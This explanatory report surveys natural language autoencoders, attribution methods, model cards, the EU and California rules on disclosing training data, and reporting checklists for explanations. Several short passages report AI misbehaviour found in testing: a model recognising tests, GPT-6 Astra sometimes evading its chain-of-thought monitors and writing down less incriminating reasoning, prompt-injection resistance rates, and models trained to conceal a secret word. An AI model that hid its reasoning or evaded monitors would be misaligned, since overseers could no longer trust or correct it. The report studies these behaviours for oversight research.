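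2. The *reconstructor* reads only that description and produces a new activation ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

An FVE of 0.7 means that the rebuilt activations have 30% of the error of always guessing the mean. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

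This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer before the main training to imitate summaries of text that Claude had written, and later penalised it for drifting too far from that style. This keeps the output in English but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every activation about rabbits and "rabbit" for every activation about mice. If the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the rebuilt activations could be perfect even though every description was wrong. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

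A false detail can also survive because the reconstructor ignores it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited a public NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The rebuilt activations scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, and the score fell noticeably for only about 2% of them. A high score therefore gives almost no support to any particular detail. The other 98% of the claims aren't necessarily false, since the rebuild may not need every true detail. The 2% is also a lower bound, because the test missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain.

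In a separate experiment with made-up texts, where the truth was known exactly, Dingeto found "private codes" like the rabbit and mouse swap in all five ordinary training runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. This made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so they probably didn't depend on odd phrasing or word order. But these checks don't rule out a consistent swap of one fact for another, because it would survive translation.

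### False details and independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and that this didn't improve during training. One description named a particular collection of Korean royal records when the text was about such records in general. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text more often than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims made the rebuild worse than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual sentences. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important with another method.

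In its own case studies, the team checked the descriptions against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The team then found training examples with translated questions but untranslated answers. In another case, the model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. In a third case, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, which changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

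These checks support the general story in each case, but not every sentence of the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the sentences more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, so it doesn't correct claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for using an NLA.

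That gap affects the most prominent use of NLAs so far. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The measure fell or stayed level when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state that merely tracked artificial-looking prompts would do the same. A transcript counts towards the 26% if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentions testing, so the figure doesn't measure how strongly Claude suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only for comparisons.

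### Predicting what would change the behaviour

An explanation of why a model did something should help people predict when it would do otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test based on this idea, using unexpected behaviour from real conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

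They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult NLA descriptions, labelled SAE features or an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about activations. None of these helped. With Gemma, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the NLA paper, so they had little reason to want this result.

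NLAs do better at identifying what an activation contains. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, and it was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the essay. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models, and recovered the word for most of them. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so it is harder to pick out from the many other things the activations represent.

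When Bazzani and Mossing used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, results improved early in training and then plateaued, whatever changes they made to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

It is also unclear how often an NLA gives investigators an idea they wouldn't have had without it. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in four of the published case studies to two older Claude models, leaving out the NLA's descriptions and the studies' conclusions. In at least six of ten attempts for each case, the models included the published cause among their first three guesses. Producing plausible causes is therefore the easier part, and an investigator still has to find out which one is right. If the cause is in the prompt, editing the prompt and running the model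 again will usually identify it better than any of these tools. No such experiment can settle whether a model privately suspected it was being tested, and the tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason to give their readings less weight.

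## What do published model documents explain?

Developers could publish attribution scores and interpretations of activations alongside their models, with test results that show how far to trust those scores and interpretations. Audits suggest that many published documents don't yet clearly describe the model's training data, which is a simpler task.

### Ten model cards

From 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten actual model cards, Puhlfürß and colleagues compiled 43 requirements for model documentation and recorded which sources covered each one. Two of the requirements concern explainability:

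| Requirement | Guidelines (of 26) | Frameworks (of 3) | Model cards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how and for whom the model generates explanations | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Explain how the developer tested the quality of the explanations | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The original model card proposal is the framework that includes neither requirement. Most of the 26 guidelines call for developers to describe how a model's explanations work, but none calls for them to report whether anyone tested those explanations. A developer could therefore satisfy all the guidelines on this point with explanations that are convincing but wrong.

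Ten cards is a very small sample. If a quarter of all model cards covered explainability, a random ten would still include none that did about 6% of the time. The result therefore makes it unlikely that most cards cover the subject, but some may. The finding is somewhat stronger because Puhlfürß and colleagues drew five of the cards at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised. The other five came from the 30 most popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in early 2025. None of the ten is a system card for a leading commercial assistant.

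All ten cards had some information on the quality of the data, the training or the results. Five provided training and evaluation data, but none explained where, how and when the developer had obtained and processed its training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a card.

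### A falling transparency score

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored 13 large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41.

About half of the drop comes from four low-scoring companies that the Index added: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. The nine returning companies averaged about 50. The researchers also changed the indicators and made several stricter. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower than before, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37.

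Mistral prepared its own report for the 2024 edition but not for 2025, so the researchers gathered what public information they could find. A company that stops answering questions can lose points even if everything it had published stays public. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

Training data was a weak area in all three editions of the Index. To score on one indicator, a developer must disclose the five largest sources of data from its own products that went into the model. Google gave a general description of its pre-training dataset and scored zero, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* uses the same stock wording, describing a "large-scale, diverse collection of data" that covers many subjects and formats, a description that would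 fit almost any large model.

The five developers that let people download their models scored higher than the eight that don't, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half. Anyone with a downloaded model can compute gradients and score its inputs. Scoring its training examples also requires the training data, which developers rarely release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data.

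### What developers write about their data

The table shows how three leading developers describe training data in the cards for some of their 2026 models. The last row covers a publicly funded Swiss model for comparison.

| Model | What the developer publishes with it about training data |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June) | A "proprietary mix" of public web content, datasets (some of them private) and synthetic data |
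| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | "diverse datasets", filtered among other things to reduce personal information |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google, August) | A reference to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | The data itself, with the weights and the training code |

Anthropic's sentence on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rules out a model trained only on licensed books, but not much else. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data as undisclosed. The description has also changed little between releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card from November, sees no meaningful difference between the card's training section and earlier versions.

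The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about the data. The next paragraph explains how reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers. That is more useful to a reader, but it is about the training method rather than the data.

Google's model cards build on one another, so a reader may need several to learn about one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the previous card for both the architecture and the data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) was meant to be an improvement, and in it Google said it hoped more information about the training dataset would help developers.

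The Swiss consortium released Apertus's training data, so an outsider can search it for a passage, as OLMoTrace does for the OLMo models, or run an attribution method on it.

### What they write about behaviour

System cards contain far more information about a model's behaviour than about its training data. Much of the information on behaviour is evidence about safety, and some of it concerns how inputs influence the model or why it behaves as it does.

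| Subject | Evidence | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Whether GPT-6 Astra follows malicious instructions hidden in material from third parties | It resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% | OpenAI's own automated attacker supplied the attempts |
| Whether Astra oversteps its limits | In a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks, it got about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability |
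| Whether Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour | Tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors | It sometimes succeeded, and it is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information |
| Whether Claude Mythos 5 suspected a test | Readings of the model's activations | Anthropic is mostly tentative about how far to trust them |

The first row measures how inputs affect outputs, but only as a rate over many attacks. If a bank's assistant gave a loan officer a wrong answer, the figure would not show her which sentence of the file caused the error. She would need to use context attribution or rerun the assistant without the suspect sentence.

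The second and third rows need to be read together because OpenAI's internal monitoring covers the chain of thought as well as the model's actions. If the monitor in the simulation did too, flags could have dropped partly because the model wrote down less of what a monitor looks for. OpenAI reports that Astra behaved better in its alignment tests overall, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. It also reports no sign that the model hides its reasoning in a code, and calls for ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

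These caveats are among the most useful parts of the card, which OpenAI published on 3 September. On 9 September OpenAI strengthened some of them by expanding its discussion of the limits of the alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had affected. Citations of a system card should therefore include the version's date.

Anthropic's cards have a similar balance. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers dangerous capabilities, misuse and behaviour as an agent, and reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every test of hidden instructions. Mowshowitz's contents list shows that the card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on the model's internals and on how well the model can control its chain of thought. These tests matter for judging whether a model is safe to release, but they mostly measure general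 tendencies and don't explain individual answers.

### What the law requires

The main legal duties to document data differ in who gets to read the result.

| Law | What the developer must document | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The public | Applies to new models since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
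| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | For high-risk systems: the origin, scope and main characteristics of the data, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it | Regulators | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | For high-risk systems: instructions for use, with information that helps to interpret the output | Organisations that use the system | Postponed to the same date |
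| California's AB 2013 | For generative AI: a high-level summary of the training datasets | The public | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |

Annex IV comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model. It covers the system's general logic, what the developer designed it to optimise, and the relevance of its parameters. For Dana's bank, that could mean documenting the scoring formula and its ten-point penalty for each inquiry. The bank would also have to describe where its 40,000 past loans came from, but would not have to estimate how much the loans from one broker had added to the penalty.

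Under Article 13, the instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A company that sold the bank a scoring model with built-in SHAP values would presumably have to describe that feature. The article doesn't specify an attribution method or a test of faithfulness, and the instructions go to the bank, not to Dana. Her right to an explanation comes from the separate rules on individual decisions.

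AB 2013 lists twelve kinds of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. A developer can give the number of data points as a general range. None of the twelve covers how any dataset affects the model's outputs.

Article 53(1)(d) is the EU duty with the most visible results so far. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template that developers must use for the summary it requires. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the template as a six-page form with three sections: general information, a list of data sources, and how the developer processed the data. The law's stated purpose for the summary is to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights, but it also calls for the summary to be "generally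 comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

Open-source models are covered too, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only on the data it added. A developer that continues to train a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

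The form covers what went into the model, but not which part of that material produced a given behaviour. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". That is a fair description of the form, and a developer's answers can be even vaguer.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

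OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives far more information than the single sentence in the system card. It states, for instance, that:

- the data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video;
- OpenAI's crawler collected web content from about March 2013 to May 2026;
- conversations in ChatGPT and Codex may be in the data, subject to users' settings and opt-outs;
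- earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, produced some of the synthetic data;
- professionals created examples of real office work.

A ChatGPT user can learn from this that her conversations might have been used to train the model and that she can opt out. A publisher can learn the name of the crawler, GPTBot, and block it.

Other answers are much less useful. The sizes come from the template's highest bands, which have no upper limit, so OpenAI would tick the same box for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens as for one trained on 100 trillion. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. When asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives.

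The largest gap concerns websites. The template requires developers to list the sites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. OpenAI fills in the field for the most relevant domain names with categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". A newspaper can't tell from this whether its articles were a major source, or were in the data at all.

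If the bank summarised its own data the same way, it might report "more than 10,000 loans, from branches, brokers and partner institutions". This would be accurate, but a regulator who suspected that one broker's loans had distorted the model would not learn the broker's name. With the name, the regulator would know which loans to remove in a retraining experiment, though the name alone wouldn't show that those loans had caused the penalty.

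### Eighty summaries

In December 2025 the policy group Open Future complained that it had seen no meaningful summaries for the newest models. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions in their model cards. By 12 January 2026 an exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries.

Their audit divides each summary into parts that match the template and applies 242 checks. The transparency checks assess whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness checks assess whether people can find the summary, understand it and act on it. The same team now keeps a public list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, the team had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F.

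| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The three leading developers have similar scores, all lower than those of the small French company Pleias and the Swiss consortium. One reason, according to auditors' notes from the AI Accountability Lab on Google's open model Gemma 4, is that the summary follows the template's structure but loses points, mainly for general statements where the form requires detail. It is also nearly identical to the summary for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers that whole family of models in one document.

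A good grade reflects a summary's quality as a document. The auditors work from what developers publish and can't inspect a closed model's training data, so they probably wouldn't notice if a detailed summary left out an embarrassing source.

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The list is preliminary, and a model may be on it only because its summary is hard to find, although the law requires developers to make summaries easy to find.

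Four of the 46 are versions of IBM's Granite. IBM also has the highest score ever on the Transparency Index, 95 out of 100. Both results can be right because the Index covers a company's disclosures across 100 subjects, while the other audit checks for a particular form. But a reader who relied on only one audit would get a very different impression of IBM depending on which one it was.

The number of summaries rose from five to 80 in less than eleven months, shortly before the EU's AI Office could begin to enforce the rule. The prospect of enforcement probably contributed, though developers also released many new models in that time. The Office is now investigating whether the summaries comply, according to press reports that the Lab cites. Developers that break the rule risk fines.

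### Why developers say little

Trade secrets are the most common reason. The choice and mixture of training data affect how good a model is, and a competitor could copy a successful recipe. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing among other things that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. xAI has since published EU summaries for two of its Grok models. The Commission accepts part of the trade secret argument, since it tries to balance confidentiality against the public's interests in its notice on the template.

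Open Future (2024) replies that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want. It accepts that developers can't share all their data, because some of it is private or under copyright, but argues that people need to know what is in the data for the same reasons. This reply is convincing for a list of major websites, which reveals little about how a developer filtered or weighted the pages, but less so for the exact proportions of a training mixture.

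Legal risk probably matters at least as much. The law firm Slaughter and May observes that developers have become more reluctant to disclose their data while rights holders have been asking for help finding their works in it. A developer that names a newspaper's website as a top source gives the newspaper a reason to sue, so developers have a strong incentive to describe their sources only by category. But the law is meant to let people enforce their rights, and an answer that prevents this defeats its purpose.

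Security concerns could also justify leaving out a few sources or technical details. Attackers who knew which small sites a developer relied on could plant harmful text there, and a detailed description of a monitor might help someone evade it. But security is a poor reason to withhold the names of the largest sites, which attackers would guess anyway.

Commercial pressure can also encourage disclosure. Stanford CRFM found that developers that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. They averaged around five times as many points on indicators about how they built their models, including the data. This may be because business customers want to know about legal risks before they buy. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell its models.

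The remaining reason is that attribution methods are immature, and developers have a better case here. Publishing influence scores as if they identified the source of an answer would often mislead readers, since different methods pick different documents and few of the scores have been checked by retraining. It is reasonable to leave such scores out of a model card or to print them only as estimates. But the immaturity of these methods doesn't justify leaving out other information about training data. OpenAI could list the websites that supplied the most data by counting the pages it had collected from each one, without using an influence function.

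## What must a document report for its explanations to be checked?

A developer that publishes attribution scores needs to report more than the method's name. SHAP scores, for example, also depend on the five mathematical choices described earlier. Listing those settings isn't enough, though, because even professional model builders misread attribution charts.

### How readers misread attributions

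Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a census dataset, a trained model and a tool that explained it. They built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

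The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but found the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model ready.

Those charts were either right or badly wrong, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested degrees of accuracy in between. The researchers showed 200 people curves on unlabelled axes and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each curve. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map highlighted that stretch with varying accuracy. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the true rule and could set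 the heat map's accuracy exactly. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback, then classified 20 more without it.

| Overlap between the heat map and the stretch that mattered | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50%, so the two least accurate heat maps were nearly useless. The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. Even with perfect heat maps, many people scored close to 50%, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heat maps were fully correct, so a developer can't offer "users found the explanations clear" as evidence that the explanations are faithful. The task was deliberately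 abstract, though. A loan applicant knows what debt is, and that knowledge might help her understand an explanation or lead her to see what she expects.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic tasks. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as possible fraud and credit risk. They saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of the Shapley value. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating to about 1.5 to 1.6 times the odds with no explanation. Common measures of explanation quality, including the deletion test, did not predict which explanations participants found clear.

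The researchers warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but it doesn't show that people followed the model more often when it was wrong. The accuracy result is also imprecise. For the version people found clearest, the data are compatible with any change in the odds of a correct decision from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about three-quarters.

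Some readers don't understand the interface well enough to interpret the scores. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people predict an AI's decisions, had 335 participants and excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check after a tutorial on the interface. Some of them may have been careless, but a third is a large share to exclude.

### Four proposals

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a checklist for anyone who reports attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey ask for:

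1. the model, its training data and the exact output explained;
2. what counts as a feature, and any rescaling or trimming of the scores for display;
3. the baseline;
4. the value function, or the way the method alters inputs;
5. the path or sampling design;
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't;
7. the sample size, random seeds and approximation error;
8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights;
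9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known failures that may apply.

Sarpong and Commey's one-paragraph illustration gives an infidelity of 0.012 for TreeSHAP explanations of a credit-risk model. Infidelity is an average squared error and the model outputs a probability of default, so the typical error is √0.012, or about 11 percentage points. Sarpong and Commey don't comment on this, and they omit the stability measure that their ninth item requires. Developers should report error in units that readers can compare with the scores.

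*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a *saliency card*, which describes an attribution method in general under ten headings. A hospital reading the card for Integrated Gradients, for instance, would learn that the method needs a carefully chosen baseline for X-rays, where black pixels can indicate a fracture.

Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also assess explanation methods, but more broadly. They cover five areas, which Sokol lists in *Taxonomy of Explainable ML* as functional, usability, operational, safety and validation. These areas include both the algorithm and the setting in which people will use the explanations.

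The *XAI Evaluation Card* documents a measure for judging the explanations that explainable AI (XAI) methods produce. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviews eleven surveys and identifies five recurring gaps. Researchers often don't say which property a measure is meant to capture, or in what settings its results are valid. Few test a measure's stability when they introduce it, few discuss disagreements with other measures, and some publish no code.

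| | Reporting checklist | Saliency card | XAI Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it documents | A particular set of scores | An attribution method | A measure of explanation quality |
| Baseline | The one used | How far results depend on settings such as the baseline | Whether the measure assumes a meaningful baseline |
| Random variation | Seeds, sample size and error | Whether repeated runs give the same scores | How stable the measure is |
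| Faithfulness | At least one result | Separate results for changes to the input, the label and the model | How an explanation could score well without being faithful |
| Readers | No item | How easy the method is to understand, and its maps to read | Whether the evaluation involved people |
| Trial with users | None reported | Nine interviews | None reported |

The most valuable addition in the XAI Evaluation Card is the question of how a method could score well without being faithful. For the deletion test, Gipiškis and Kurasova answer that a method could pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural. Their sample card treats a high deletion score as good, but it links to the code for *RISE*, where a low score is good. The template needs a new field that states whether higher or lower scores are better.

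Only the saliency cards have been tested much. Eight of the nine people Boggust and colleagues interviewed had used attribution methods before, and all eight had chosen one by its popularity. Within a few minutes of using the cards, people could pick a method that suited their priorities. The interviews didn't test whether their choices led to better explanations. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) adapted criteria from the fact sheets as interview questions, but to evaluate a different kind of document.

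Published model documents show little sign of any of the four. Boggust and colleagues offer templates online, and Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. None of the ten model cards in the audit by Puhlfürß and colleagues covered how the model's explanations work.

### A sample entry for a lending model

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has 30 inputs, and Dana again scores 520. The middle column below shows an entry the bank could write, and **every value in it is invented**. The right-hand column lists what a reader cannot tell from a typical one-line entry, "Key features were identified with SHAP".

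| Field | Sample entry (invented values) | What the one-line entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object explained | Dana's score of 520 from version 3.2 of the network, but not any later decision by a loan officer | Whether the features matter for one person or for the whole model, and which version |
| Method and version | Kernel SHAP, version 1.4 of the bank's code, with 5,000 sampled sets of features | Which of the methods called SHAP |
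| Target output | The score in points, before the bank applies its cut-off of 540 | Whether the scores explain points, a probability or a decision |
| Baseline | 500 past applicants who scored 540 to 549, with an average of 545 | Whom the bank compared her with |
| Value function | Interventional: unknown features take values from the baseline group, whatever Dana's other features are | Whether a feature could get credit without being used |
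| Result | Debt payments −14, inquiries −6, income −5, the other 27 features 0 in total | Which features, in which direction and by how much |
| Sampling error | Each contribution has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs | Whether another run would pick the same features |
| Sanity check | With random weights in the network, the new scores have a correlation of 0.04 with the originals | Whether the scores depend on what the model learned |
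| Faithfulness | For 1,000 refused applicants, the bank replaced each of the top two features with baseline values. The score's actual change differed from the contribution by 3 points on average, and by 5 for applicants under 25. Contributions of zero would have been wrong by 9 | Whether anyone tested the explanations, how, and for whom they work badly |
| Known failures | Debt payments and inquiries have a correlation of 0.6, so some altered applications are unrealistic. The method splits joint effects between features | Where the scores are likely to mislead |
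| Claims not supported | That improving either of the top two features would get Dana the loan, that they cause people to default, or that the model treats groups equally | All of this |

The contributions add up to −25, the gap between Dana and the baseline group. Inquiries rank ahead of income by only one point, so sampling error could reverse their order. If the errors in the two contributions are independent and roughly normal, income would rank ahead in about one run in four. A letter that gives two reasons could therefore change with the random seed. The bank could average more runs or name all three features.

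Comparing the error with the error from assuming every contribution is zero shows whether it is large. An error of 3 points would be poor if the contributions were usually about 3 points, because assuming zero would give about the same error.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist lacks the last field, although its item on known failures comes close. The field warns readers against taking a contribution as advice, which is the mistake they are most likely to make. None of the user studies above tested whether such a warning works, and Kaur and colleagues' participants misread the charts despite having a tutorial. The bank should try the entry on some applicants and ask them what they would do next.

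Filling in these fields makes the explanation specific enough to check, but a regulator would also need access to the network, the 500 baseline records and the random seeds to repeat the calculation and run its own tests. Dana would have to rely on the regulator, since the baseline records belong to other people.

### The same fields for training data

Sarpong and Commey's checklist excludes training data attribution, but a claim about training data needs much the same information. Here is an entry, again with invented values, for the bank's original formula and the broker whose loans the bank suspected.

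| Field | Sample entry (invented values) |
|---|---|
| Claim | 300 loans from one broker raised the penalty for each inquiry from 6 points to 10 |
| Model and data | Version 1.0 of the formula, fitted to 40,000 loans, of which the 300 are 0.75% |
| Output measured | The penalty for each inquiry, and Dana's score |
| Change to the data | Removal of all 300 loans together |
| Method and estimate | An influence function predicted that the penalty would fall by 3 points |
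| Retraining result | It fell by 4 points, and the other parameters stayed the same |
| Comparison | Removing 300 random loans, repeated 200 times, never moved the penalty by more than 0.3 points |
| Known failures | Similar loans from other brokers remain in the data and may have the same effect |
| Claims not supported | That these loans caused Dana's refusal. Without them she would score 532, still below 540 |

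The random removals serve as a baseline. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether removing any 300 loans would have changed the penalty just as much.

For a language model, the developer would also have to state which stage of training the claim covers, how much of the training text the method searched, and whether it scored tokens, passages or whole documents. The entry should name the optimiser the method assumes and give the number of retraining runs and how much their results varied. If the developer did no retraining, they should write "none", so that readers don't mistake an estimate for a result tested by retraining.

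### Will anyone read it?

One objection is that almost nobody will read an entry this long and developers won't want to write it. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) makes the second point about documentation in general, arguing that forms people must fill in by hand duplicate work and have historically not caught on.

Layered documents might help with the first problem. Crisan and colleagues built a model card that opens with a short bulleted summary and reveals technical details when the reader expands a section. Readers can also type in their own sentences and see how the model classifies them. Of 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning, 18 found this card easier to read and understand than a standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four found the text, charts and options too much.

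This evidence is encouraging but limited. The analysts looked at the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the new one, which also had plainer language, warnings and a better layout. So the study can't separate the effect of layering from the rest. It also relied on the analysts' own impressions, which Baer and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to understanding.

One risk of layering is that readers may not open the part with the detail that would change their minds. In an earlier round of Crisan and colleagues' interviews, an expert thought a model performed well for one group of people, then reconsidered after noticing how few examples the performance figure was based on. The uncertainty about the order of Dana's second and third reasons therefore belongs in her letter, while the number of sampled feature sets can go in the technical record.

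Her letter could also include a counterfactual explanation, which would probably be more useful to her than the contributions. An interactive version could let her try changes herself.

Software can record most of the technical fields, including the version, baseline, seeds and sampling error, when it calculates the scores. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest dividing the work similarly for their cards, with a language model drafting the factual fields and the researcher writing those that need judgement, such as known failures.

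Reuel and colleagues have built a working system of this kind for benchmark results. It gathers information from existing sources into one record, with separate views for researchers and policy readers, and covers 5,816 models. But software can't recover details that nobody recorded, such as a baseline or a random seed. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same result, the outside group had filled in 16.6% of those details and the developer none.
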